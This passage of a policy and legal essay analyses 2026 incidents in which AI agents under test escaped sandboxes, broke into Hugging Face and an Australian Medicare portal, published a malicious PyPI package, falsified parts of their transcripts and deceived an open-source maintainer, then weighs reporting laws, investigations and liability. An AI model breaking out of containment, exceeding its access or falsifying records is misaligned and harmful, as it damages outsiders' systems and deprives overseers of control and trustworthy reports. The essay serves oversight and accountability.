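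Physically separating a data centre from the internet would cost even more. According to *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler told Fortune that research teams would have to be stationed at data centres around the world. He doubts the extra security would justify the expense.

A university group or a small nonprofit could not meet a rule that required all of this. If only large developers could meet it, they would become the only judges of their own models' most dangerous abilities. Hurel and colleagues found that developers restrict access out of concern for security, and small evaluators already struggle to get it as a result. Lax containment would give developers another reason to refuse.

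Rules that match the controls to the test would exclude fewer people. An academic who studies fraud with simulated tools doesn't need a red team or a night shift. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* is AISI's guide to its own tools for tests that run an agent's code, and Australia's advisory guidance addresses small businesses as well as large organisations. Such help makes a sandbox cheaper to build but doesn't pay for someone to watch it. For the most dangerous tests, small evaluators could share a facility that a government or an independent body has already checked. They could also use the developer's systems, but the developer could then see their methods and control their access.

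Government backing doesn't guarantee access either. ITPro, citing Politico, reports that the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic in September not to share new models with AISI until US authorities had tested them. In October Narayan confirmed that AISI was testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, in The Indian Express, quotes his warning that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

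### Running the same tasks both ways

Evaluators could measure the effect of sealing a test by running the same tasks in sealed and open environments. Both versions would need the same model, instructions, token budget and starting tools. Otherwise, a difference in results might come from a missing program rather than the lack of internet access. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) compares results on 165 web tasks, task by task, while varying the prompts and the number of actions allowed. The websites were reset before each evaluation. The same method would work for varying internet access.

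Suppose an agent attempts 100 hacking tasks once in each environment, with these invented results:

| | Solved in the open | Not solved in the open |
|---|---|---|
| Solved when sealed | 40 | 4 |
| Not solved when sealed | 12 | 44 |

The agent scores 44% when sealed and 52% with internet access. The result changed on 16 tasks, of which the agent passed 12 only with internet access and 4 only without it. If internet access had no effect, a change in either direction would be equally likely, and a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 8% of the time. With 200 tasks and the same proportions, that chance would fall below 1%.

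The evaluator should report out-of-scope actions alongside the scores, including attempts that a barrier blocked. Otherwise an agent that solved more tasks by breaking into strangers' systems would look more capable. The evaluator should also record signs that the model suspected a test in either environment.

Measuring out-of-scope behaviour requires many runs. If the true rate of such behaviour were 10% in a sealed environment and 20% in an open one, an evaluator would need about 200 runs in each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. About 40 of the open runs would then go out of scope, and a monitor that caught 90% of them would miss four. Evaluators should not run that experiment on the public internet. The open environment would have to consist of live systems belonging to organisations that had agreed to take part, with a firewall around them and read-only access to the rest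 of the web.

If the sealed and open scores were close, evaluators would have little reason to ask for open access when measuring ability. If the open scores were consistently eight points higher, evaluators could add that margin to sealed scores rather than expose strangers to every new model. If agents went out of scope more often in open tests, sealed tests would be making them look safer than they are. Evaluators would have to repeat the comparison as models changed, because a margin measured on one generation might be wrong for the next.

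## Which laws reach a model still being tested, and who must be told

Even a careful evaluator may find that its agent has broken into a stranger's computer. Someone then has to tell the owner, and perhaps a regulator. Europe, California and New York have passed AI laws with reporting duties, but legislators aimed those duties mainly at products on sale and at disasters, and a break-in during a test is usually neither.

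### Europe's exclusion for testing before release

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, does not apply to research, testing or development that takes place before a company puts an AI system or model on the market or into service (Article 2(8)). Other EU law still applies, so an evaluator whose agent copies strangers' personal data must follow data protection rules.

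The exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions". The Act defines this as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulated environment, to gather data and check that the system meets the Act's requirements. A company testing high-risk software, such as a program that screens job applicants, on real people generally needs a regulator's approval for its plan and the participants' informed consent. It must also be able to reverse or disregard the program's decisions, and must report serious incidents.

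Those conditions suit a trial of recruitment software much better than a hacking test that goes wrong. Anthropic thought its agents were inside a simulation and was measuring their hacking ability, not checking a product against the Act. On a strict reading, such a test stays within the exclusion even after the agent has broken into a real company, because the definition depends on the test's purpose, not on where the agent ends up. AISI's July test comes closer because AISI knowingly used the real internet, but AISI wasn't checking compliance either, and it is a British government body outside the EU.

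The Act has separate duties for general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. It excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before release from this category. Once a developer puts one of the most capable general-purpose models on the EU market, the developer must test it adversarially, secure it, and reduce any large-scale risks, including those from its development. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer must also report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". These are incidents that lead to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

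A voluntary code of practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply, sets deadlines for the first report. A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harm, counted from when it learns that its model was involved. The code also calls for developers to evaluate models at set points during development, so it has some effect before release.

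The attack on Hugging Face shows how awkward the boundary between released and unreleased models is. GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale, so the duties for released models covered it if OpenAI offered it in the EU. The research model, which did most of the damage, was never meant for release. It might still be covered if it came from the same large initial training run as a released model, because the Commission's guidelines treat everything a developer builds from one such run as part of the same model's life. Otherwise, the AI Office could demand a report on GPT-5.6 Sol but would have a weak claim to one on the research model.

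### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, applies to any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. It therefore reaches a model before release. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority. Four kinds of event count:

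- Someone accesses, alters or steals a model's parameters without permission, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception inside an evaluation designed to elicit it does not count.

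"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of a few listed things, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evading its developer's control.

None of the test incidents disclosed in 2026 is known to have injured anyone or caused close to a billion dollars in damage, so deception is the only remaining ground for reporting them. The exception for evaluations makes sense, because a developer that tests whether a model will lie to its monitors might run fewer tests if it had to notify the emergency office each time the model lied.

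However, the exception covers only evaluations designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI's July evaluation was designed to measure hacking. The exception therefore probably did not apply when some of the agents falsified parts of their transcripts. Even so, OpenAI would have had to report the falsification only if it showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. The outside researchers saw only small-scale falsification, so OpenAI could reasonably have concluded that it did not show such a risk. A critic could answer that the same group of agents was attacking another company at the time.

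AISI's incident falls outside the legal definition for a different reason. Mythos 5 lied to an open-source maintainer, not to its developer, and the definition covers only deception of the developer, regardless of the test's purpose.

SB 53 gives officials some information about unreleased models. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish how they manage catastrophic risk from their own internal use of models, and must send the emergency office summaries of their assessments, normally every three months. But developers do these assessments themselves, and giving a model to an outside organisation mainly for evaluation doesn't count as deploying it, so it doesn't trigger the reports they must publish when they release a model.

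New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 defined incidents more broadly. It included a model acting without a user's request, if this gave clear evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. That wording might have covered the attack on Hugging Face. The governor and legislators then agreed on amendments that brought the law much closer to California's, so the 72-hour deadline applies to a narrower set of events.

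All of these reports go to officials, and none of the three laws makes a developer tell the person whose system its agent entered. Ordinary data-breach laws usually put the duty to notify on the organisation that held the data, which can't notify anyone if it hasn't noticed the break-in.

### Two bills in Congress

The United States has no federal law that requires developers to report what their agents do in tests. Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand introduced S. 5601 on September 29, 2026. The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026) reports that the bill would require large AI contractors to tell the Defense Department within 72 hours about anything that presents an "acute national security risk". The Senate referred the bill to its Armed Services Committee, and it had not become law as of October.

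The Senate bill would cover only contractors that have, or are seeking, at least $100 million in Pentagon AI contracts. A contractor would also need to have spent $1 billion on AI research over three years or use a model from a company that had. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes the bill as a way to oversee commercial models that the Defense Department already uses. The bill is mainly about people stealing or sabotaging models. An agent that broke out of a test would come under the 72-hour rule only if the breakout endangered national security.

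In the House, Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act comes closer to addressing the problem. It would give developers seven days to tell the Department of Commerce about dangerous activity, including attempts by a model to evade human oversight or resist shutdown, according to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. Developers could file a first report in good faith and add to it as they learned more. Commerce would decide which models were capable enough to be covered.

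### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, learned of it almost three months later. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the breach from nearly 100 pages of government emails and text messages. All dates in the table are Australian. The break-in happened early on June 19 there, when it was still June 18 in the United States.

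| Date | Event | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent gets into the portal between about 4 and 5 a.m. | 0 |
| August 12 | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the breach | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| September 11 | Services Australia's security team sees the email | 84 |
| September 15 | The agency confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline | 88 |
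| September 19 | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute find out | 92 |
| October 6 | OpenAI apologises at a parliamentary hearing | 109 |

OpenAI had given the agent a research question, not a hacking test. It asked how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that such questions train a model to find and analyse public information. When the agent had trouble finding the answer, it got into the non-public part of the portal and searched the system's files and source code for it. OpenAI never meant to release the model, which was experimental and ran without the full safeguards of a public product.

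It is less clear whether the run was training or a test. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) places the breach "during internal training and evaluation". The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* reports that OpenAI said it happened during evaluation. A regulator whose powers covered only evaluations would have had to establish which it was before it could act. The run would have been covered either way by rules for any capable agent with reduced safeguards and a route to real systems, or by a single set of rules that applied from training to release.

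The case is also a test of how much a reporting deadline would have helped. The next table shows how each rule would have worked if it had applied and its reporting period had started on August 12.

| Rule | Deadline | Latest date for a report | Would the breach have met the rule's definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | August 15 | Probably not, with no death, injury or sign of catastrophic risk |
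| S. 5601 | 72 hours | August 15 | Only if it presented an acute national security risk |
| EU code of practice | 5 days | August 17 | Probably not, since the model was unreleased and the portal outside the EU |
| House AI Incident Reporting Act | 7 days | August 19 | Doubtful, unless it counted as evading oversight |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days | August 27 | Probably not, for the same reasons as New York |

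Of the 83 days of delay, 54 passed before OpenAI had recorded the breach. Even a 72-hour deadline starting then would have brought the notice forward by only 26 days, so better monitoring would have saved more time than a stricter deadline. A later break-in in New South Wales provides some evidence for this. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that OpenAI was by then monitoring training in real time and warned the state government within 48 hours.

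Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the October hearing that the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts. He now thinks it is better to notify people with partial information. But in its first email, OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, and a briefing for the responsible minister repeated this on September 18. Ten days later, IT-Online reports, OpenAI published an account in which the model had retrieved internal files and credentials. An early notice is still useful, because the agency could have taken the portal offline a month sooner, but the sender has to correct any errors and the recipient shouldn't treat the notice as a finding.

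The email also went to the wrong place. Kwon said his colleagues saw the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical counterparts. Services Australia's security team took about 36 hours to notice the message and initially rated the impact as low, and nine days passed before the prime minister's office heard about it. A designated government contact who had to pass on the report might have shortened those nine days, but a legal deadline for developers would not have.

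### What practices 8 to 10 ask for

The October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA is voluntary, but it goes further than the state laws by covering the people whose systems an agent has reached. National Law Review explains that, under Practice 8, an organisation should notify everyone whose systems its agents compromised or exploited, including those that were not the final target. In the July attack, that would include both Hugging Face and the owner of the exposed application on Modal. The organisation should also give the victims' security staff a timeline and transcripts, and share what it has learned with the other companies involved in the test.

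Victims need to be told quickly, partly because companies delete old logs. Parnes points out that many keep them for only 90 days. Services Australia was still checking its logs on September 18, 91 days after the break-in. With a 90-day limit, it would already have been losing its record of the break-in. Parnes also notes that the guidance tells a developer to cancel only the credentials it controls. A victim has to cancel its own, and it can't do that until someone tells it to.

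He advises companies to make themselves easy for developers to find and to write notification terms into their contracts with agent vendors. This advice may work for a vendor's customers, but Services Australia was not OpenAI's customer in this matter. It had a public inbox for security reports, where the message went unread for a day and a half.

Practice 9 is about telling the government. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from the agency's May workshop, distinguishes incident reporting from information sharing, which people often confuse. Incident reporting means formally notifying a designated authority that a qualifying event has occurred. Information sharing is a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and others so that they can learn from one another.

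The guidance says an organisation should first meet its existing legal duties, which may include reporting a cybersecurity incident to CISA or law enforcement. It should then voluntarily tell the AI centres at NIST and NSA about control incidents and near misses. National Law Review says these voluntary reports should concentrate on what the agent did without permission and why, not only on which system it got into. In the Medicare case, an ordinary breach report would describe a weakness in a web server, and a voluntary report to NIST would also need to explain why an agent with a question about skin medicine looked for that weakness.

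Under Practice 10, the organisation tells the public. The Vanguard USA reports that the agencies want it to share details, where appropriate, as early as feasible. Victims may disagree, and on September 18 Services Australia's security chief wrote that he would seek OpenAI's agreement to publish nothing about the Medicare breach without mutual consent. A victim has good reason to ask for silence while a weakness is unrepaired, but the portal had already been offline for three days. By then OpenAI had reportedly planned to publish other incidents within six business days if they were ready and within 12 if they needed a minor investigation.

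The guidance doesn't discuss legal privilege, the right to keep certain communications with lawyers out of court, so National Law Review advises companies to consider running their investigations under a lawyer's direction. That is ordinary advice for a company that fears a lawsuit, but it could also slow disclosure by making the company more reluctant to hand over the transcripts and timelines that Practice 8 asks for.

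NIST plans further work on AI incident reporting, though MeriTalk notes that the agency has set no deadlines. Australia's plans go further. On November 10 its government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the Medicare breach. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes one of them, which is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting" that would cover misaligned behaviour and incidents caused by agents. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that accepting a recommendation to consider mandatory reporting does not create a duty to report.

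The government has also announced a new regulator, which would have "significant penalties" available, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). UA.News' *Австралія розгляне обов’язкове повідомлення про інциденти з ШІ*, summarising a report in The Guardian, lists six duties under consideration, including keeping safety controls in place throughout a model's development and use, notifying the government quickly of incidents, and allowing independent evaluation. A duty that began with development would close the gap left by the EU's exclusion. Companies that report on time could expect some protection from penalties, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. Such protection seems sensible because, as Kwon agreed at the hearing, the Medicare breach might never have come to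 light if OpenAI had not sent its email.

### Who investigates

The developer nearly always investigates first, because it has the transcripts. OpenAI is reviewing training and test runs going back to November 2025. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that the review involves about 50 petabytes of data and 7,000 specialised processors, and costs more than $500,000 a day. Few outside bodies could afford that. OpenAI has so far informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. A notice doesn't prove that an agent broke in, but the number suggests that developers have described only a small share of the cases in detail. Parnes counts roughly 30 accounts disclosed by four developers between July and October, and puts the true number of incidents above 80.

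Outside researchers can check the developer's conclusions, as Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt did during their six days at OpenAI. They had no legal power to demand documents, and they saw what OpenAI agreed to show them.

Official bodies can have that power, but they have used it less than one might expect. An official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency for consumer protection and competition, confirmed to Reuters on September 30 that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. The FTC's main authority is over unfair or deceptive business practices, so it is well placed to investigate whether a company kept its public safety promises, though probably less so to judge the design of a sandbox.

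Australia's parliamentary committee on AI questioned OpenAI and Anthropic in public on October 6. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to attend and sent Kwon instead. The hearing produced some useful evidence, including the reason for the late notice, and both companies said they would welcome mandatory reporting. But members of parliament had to rely largely on what the companies told them. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said the company had looked for similar cases in Australia and found none, but the committee had no way to repeat the search.

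The Australian Federal Police did not open an investigation. HeadTopics reports that they told the committee nobody had formally reported a crime. The government's rapid review had better access to the evidence, but Services Australia was one of the agencies that carried it out, according to Bot Mutiny, so the organisation that had left the email unread helped to assess the response. The government published the review's recommendations but not its findings, so outsiders can't tell how critical the reviewers were of their own agencies.

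### What makes an investigator independent

Several developers had called for outside evaluators to work inside their companies, and on September 18 more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed an open letter on how that should happen. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets out five conditions, which cover investigations of serious incidents as well as tests of models.

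Evaluators should be independent. A developer should not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make their payment depend on what they find. Evaluators should have the final say over their reports and disclose any conflicts of interest. Developers should bring in several organisations with different expertise and let them disagree in public.

Evaluators should also be open about their methods, their findings and the access they had. A developer may redact a report only for a limited time and for a few reasons, such as security or customers' privacy. It must not retaliate against an evaluator for an unflattering conclusion, and the evaluator needs funding that will continue after such a conclusion. Evaluators should have the same access as the developer's own senior risk staff, including private conversations with employees.

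Wijk and colleagues' investigation met some of these conditions. They published findings that embarrassed OpenAI, but their six days of access fell short of what a senior employee has. The assessments that OpenAI arranged in November do not fully meet the condition on private conversations with staff. Some of the letter's signatories work for METR, Transluce and other evaluators that stand to gain from wider access, which is a reason to read the letter with some care. But most of the conditions would also restrict the evaluators.

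The letter was written on the assumption that the developer is under suspicion and the evaluator acts as the check on it. In AISI's July incident, the evaluator had set up the test, then decided which runs to examine closely and how to weigh its own faulty instructions against the model's behaviour. Irregular likewise audited the environment it had built.

Anthropic is not neutral either, because it built the model. METR's review of both organisations' transcripts is better than having each judge its own part, but METR also evaluates Anthropic's models and needs the company's cooperation to continue. The field has so few experts that most qualified investigators will have worked with at least one of the parties.

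The forum's conditions could be applied to evaluators with few changes. An evaluator whose test had reached outsiders would hand its logs, instructions and internal messages to an investigator that had no part in designing the test and didn't depend on the evaluator for money or access. For a government institute, the investigator might come from another country's institute, as long as the two had not run the test together. The federal accident investigator that Arnold and Llerena propose would be a stronger choice, because it could demand evidence from the developer, the evaluator and the environment supplier, and would not need any of them to invite it back.

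## Who pays and who is punished when a test harms an outsider

An investigation can establish what an agent did, but it doesn't repair the damage or decide whether anyone broke the law. Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question, according to *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026).

Several organisations were involved when Anthropic's agent published the malicious package on PyPI. Suppose one of the security firms whose systems ran the package spent $200,000 (an invented figure) replacing credentials and checking its database. The firm could try to recover the money from Anthropic, Irregular or PyPI.

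Anthropic was the developer and the evaluator, and it wrote the agent's instructions. Irregular supplied the network, which both companies wrongly believed was closed. PyPI hosted the package.

PyPI has the best defence. Anyone can publish there, it removed the package quickly, and Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act generally protects websites from liability for what others post. PyPI might also have a claim of its own, since it forbids malicious packages. Mondaq suggests that breach of a platform's terms may be the most immediate basis for a legal claim when an agent misuses a service. However, a free registry would struggle to show much financial loss.

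The security firm probably opened the package deliberately to inspect it. If its own scanner then leaked the credentials that let the agent into its database, a court could reduce the firm's compensation to reflect its carelessness. Anthropic and Irregular would still be liable for the rest. Neither company wanted this to happen, which matters a great deal in criminal law but much less in a civil claim.

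### What a prosecutor would have to prove

The main US hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), and the British one is the Computer Misuse Act 1990. Offences under both require a forbidden act and a particular state of mind. The table lists the offences that best fit cases where an agent gets out of a test.

| Offence | What the accused must intend or know | Where less is enough |
|---|---|---|
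| CFAA (a)(2): getting information from a computer without authorisation | The accused meant to access the computer | Nowhere |
| CFAA (a)(5)(A): sending harmful code | The accused knowingly sent the code and meant to cause damage | Nowhere |
| CFAA (a)(5)(B): damage after a break-in | The accused meant to access the computer | Recklessness about the damage |
| CFAA (a)(5)(C): damage and loss after a break-in | The accused meant to access the computer | No state of mind needed for the damage and loss |
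| Computer Misuse Act, section 1: unauthorised access | The accused meant to get access and knew it was unauthorised | Nowhere |
| Computer Misuse Act, section 3: impairing a computer | The accused knew the act was unauthorised | Recklessness about the impairment |
| Computer Misuse Act, section 3ZA: serious damage, for example to human welfare or the economy | The accused knew the act was unauthorised | Recklessness about the serious damage |

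A reckless person knows of a serious risk and takes it without good reason. Under both laws, a person can be guilty if they were reckless about the damage, but not if they were only reckless about the break-in that led to it. The staff who started Anthropic's test intended the agent to break into a practice machine, which they had permission to attack. They didn't intend to access a security firm's database and didn't know the agent was doing so. On those facts, none of the seven offences applies to them.

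Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, are more open to criminal liability. They think a prosecutor could call it reckless to give a highly capable model a hacking task with its safeguards off and some connection to the internet. That would help prove reckless damage under (a)(5)(B), but the prosecutor would still have to prove intentional access.

They rely partly on *United States v. Morris* (1991), in which a student released a self-replicating program that spread much further than he expected and crashed computers across the country. The appeals court upheld his conviction because the law required him to intend only the access, not the damage. But Morris wrote his program to get into other people's computers, whereas an evaluator who believes the network is sealed does not intend to access anyone else's. The other case they cite has the same limitation, because Porsche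 meant to send the remote software update that allegedly damaged cars.

AISI is in a slightly different position because it deliberately gave its agents internet access, but that does not mean it intended them to break into any system.

A prosecutor might instead argue wilful blindness, which Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) discusses as a way to prove knowledge. In a 2011 patent case, the US Supreme Court said that a wilfully blind person believes a fact is probably true and deliberately avoids confirming it. Turning off an alarm because it keeps reporting escapes might meet that test, but forgetting to check a connection doesn't. Of the facts in the public record, a prosecutor would most want to explore OpenAI's decision to let a run continue after the June alert. Before resuming testing, however, the company did block the weak points it had found, so the decision looks more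 like poor judgement than deliberate ignorance.

Alston & Bird distinguishes three situations. If someone orders an agent to hack a company, that person is guilty, just as if they had used any other tool. If someone gives an agent vague instructions, their guilt depends on how predictable the break-in was. If the agent does something nobody anticipated, intent is very hard to prove unless the operator ignored warnings or knowingly gave the agent too many permissions. A hacking test doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories, because the evaluator orders a break-in, but into a fictional company.

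The British rules lead to much the same result. Under section 3, "doing" an act includes causing it, so it doesn't matter that an agent typed the commands. The accused must still know that the act is unauthorised. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* identifies a possible gap and raises the question of whether recklessly or negligently releasing a system that can cause real cyber harm should be an offence. A negligence offence would expose a researcher to prosecution for one wrong network setting, which might make careful people leave the field. An offence limited to recklessness would be easier to justify, because it would cover only people who knew that an agent might escape and ran the test anyway without good reason.

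In the United States, Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026 directs the Attorney General to prioritize Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) cases against people who use AI to break into computers. The order can change which cases prosecutors pursue, but not what they have to prove. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record each decision to remove a safeguard, who approved it, and what containment they relied on, because a company can use a documented risk assessment to defend itself against a charge of recklessness. The same document can also prove that the company knew the risk, so it protects the company only if the company acted on what it recorded.

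Victims can sue under the CFAA too, normally if they lost at least $5,000 within a year. But they have to prove one of the Act's offences, including the intent it requires, and the Act rules out claims for negligently designed software. For the firm in the PyPI case, an ordinary negligence claim looks more promising.

### Negligence, and what an evaluator should have foreseen

Someone suing for negligence has to show that the defendant owed a duty to take reasonable care, failed to take it, and so caused a foreseeable kind of harm. They don't have to show that the defendant intended any harm. Minnesota Lawyer's *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* (2026) predicts that most civil suits against AI companies will depend on negligence claims.

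The security firm may have trouble showing that it was owed a duty of care. Courts readily find a duty not to injure people or damage their property, but they are much more reluctant when the only loss is money. In 2019 California's Supreme Court ruled that businesses near a huge gas leak could not recover lost income in negligence, because the leak had not injured them or damaged their property. English courts apply a similar rule. If the firm lost only staff time, its claim could fail for lack of a duty even if Anthropic and Irregular had been careless. The claim would be stronger if the firm could persuade the court that altered data or a corrupted system counts as damaged property.

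Breach depends on what a reasonable evaluator would have done. American judges sometimes use a formula from a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose, under which a defendant is careless if

B < P × L,

where B is the cost of a precaution, P the probability of the harm without it, and L the size of the harm. Suppose, with invented figures, that an escape would do $5 million of damage and that the evaluator puts the chance of one at 1 in 1,000. The expected loss is $5,000. Skipping a $1,000 network check would be careless, but declining to spend $40,000 on round-the-clock supervision would not. If new evidence raises the chance to 1 in 100, the expected loss becomes $50,000 and the supervision is worth paying for as well.

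The disclosures of July and August 2026 were new evidence of this kind. Evaluators knew from July 21 that agents could break out of a sandbox and attack a company, from July 30 that an environment could be open when both the developer and its supplier thought it was closed, and from August 4 that an agent with permission to use the internet might try to deceive strangers. An evaluator who ran an unchecked hacking test in September could hardly claim that harm from it was unforeseeable.

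Earlier tests are harder to judge. Anthropic's agent published its package before Anthropic or AISI had disclosed anything, so Anthropic could say that nobody foresaw an agent going to such lengths. But courts generally ask whether the type of harm was foreseeable, not its exact course, and a claimant would answer that security engineers have long known that software gets out through badly configured networks.

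AISI's agents went out of scope four days after both OpenAI's disclosure and AISI's own findings on cheating, which makes the timing awkward. OpenAI had private warnings from June. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes the state's attorney general calling the July attack "entirely foreseeable" and OpenAI describing it as a "warning shot". OpenAI's description implies that a second attack is foreseeable, but it isn't an admission that the first one was.

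In a joint letter of August 4, several states had already written that OpenAI failed to confirm that its isolated environment was isolated (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). A simple check would not have revealed the previously unknown flaw that the agents used in July. The criticism is fairer if it means that OpenAI should have stopped relying on a service that agents had already taken over once.

US courts generally don't let a claimant use later repairs as proof of earlier carelessness, so a company can improve its sandbox without making its legal position worse. That rule doesn't cover a detailed account of what went wrong. Publishing one helps other evaluators but also gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue.

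Finally, the claimant must show that the carelessness caused the harm. Anthropic's own view that proper isolation would have prevented its incidents would help the claimant. California has largely ruled out the defense that the agent made its own decision and so broke the chain of causes. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes Civil Code section 1714.46, in force since January 1, which bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending itself by saying that the system "autonomously caused the harm". Defendants can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that somebody else was at fault.

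The word "agent" causes confusion because in law it means a person who acts on behalf of another, such as an employee. An employer often has to pay for what an employee does at work, even if the employer was careful. The American Law Institute's Restatement of Agency, a summary of the law that judges often follow, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, not as an agent. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit that is suing OpenAI, as saying that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents". A court would have to extend the law about employees to software, although LASST's wording makes the claim sound like settled law.

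### Liability without carelessness

Some activities are so dangerous that whoever carries them out must pay for the resulting harm, even if they took every reasonable precaution. Lawyers call this strict liability, and the standard example is blasting with explosives. Many US courts use six factors to decide whether an activity qualifies, but no court has applied them to agent tests.

| Factor | For strict liability | Against |
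|---|---|---|
| A high risk of some harm | In AISI's open test, 21% of Mythos 5 runs went out of scope | Anthropic's first review found six bad runs in 141,006 |
| The harm is likely to be great | Agents gained administrative control of several Hugging Face computer clusters in under 13 hours | No test incident is known to have injured anyone |
| Reasonable care can't remove the risk | OpenAI's agents got out through a flaw nobody knew about | A working firewall would have prevented most of the other incidents |
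| The activity is uncommon | Few organisations run highly capable agents with the filters off | Security companies run attack software every day |
| The place is unsuitable | An agent on the open internet can reach almost anyone | A sealed range is about the best place there is to do this |
| The danger outweighs the value | Sealed tests or willing targets could supply much of the same knowledge | Tests can reveal a danger before the public meets it |

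The third factor probably weakens the case for strict liability the most. In 1990 a federal appeals court refused to impose strict liability on a chemical company whose toxic cargo had leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago. Careful handling could have prevented the leak, so the court considered negligence law adequate. The same reasoning applies to Irregular's open network. OpenAI's escape in July is a better candidate for strict liability, though the June warning gives a claimant plenty of evidence for an ordinary negligence claim.

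Strict liability would do more to help a victim who can't show what the evaluator did wrong. The evaluator has the logs. Hugging Face, for example, could see its own systems but not OpenAI's decisions. Strict liability would also make the evaluator consider the full harm to outsiders when deciding whether to open a connection. But an evaluator who checked everything and still caused harm because of an unknown flaw would pay as much as one who checked nothing, and some small testing firms might stop testing.

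A narrower rule could apply strict liability only when the evaluator knowingly gives an agent with reduced safeguards access to strangers' systems. Even then, victims might receive little compensation. The most recent Restatement reserves this form of strict liability for activities that threaten physical harm, and stealing credentials does not clearly qualify. The English rule is narrower still because it protects land from dangerous things that escape from a neighbour's land.

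### When the evaluator is a government

AISI is part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so a claimant would sue the department. Most such claims were impossible until the Crown Proceedings Act 1947 made the government liable for wrongs by its staff in much the same way as a private employer. The claimant would need to show that someone at AISI was careless, for example by leaving out any instruction about the internet. The UK Supreme Court confirmed in 2018 that public bodies generally owe the same duty as anyone else not to cause injury by their own actions.

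AISI would have good defences to a negligence claim over its July case. Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms 'unprompted' cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that the institute knew of no real-world harm, and the English law of negligence doesn't compensate people for wasted time or annoyance. The open-source maintainer whom the agent tried to deceive might do better under data protection law, which binds the government and allows compensation for distress. Mythos 5 researched the project's maintainers, and AISI's department may count as the organisation responsible for that use of their personal data. Nobody is known to have brought such a claim.

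If the maintainer lived in the United States and sued there, the department could claim immunity as part of a foreign state. The exception for wrongs committed on US soil generally applies only when the whole wrong happened there, and AISI's staff made their decisions in Britain.

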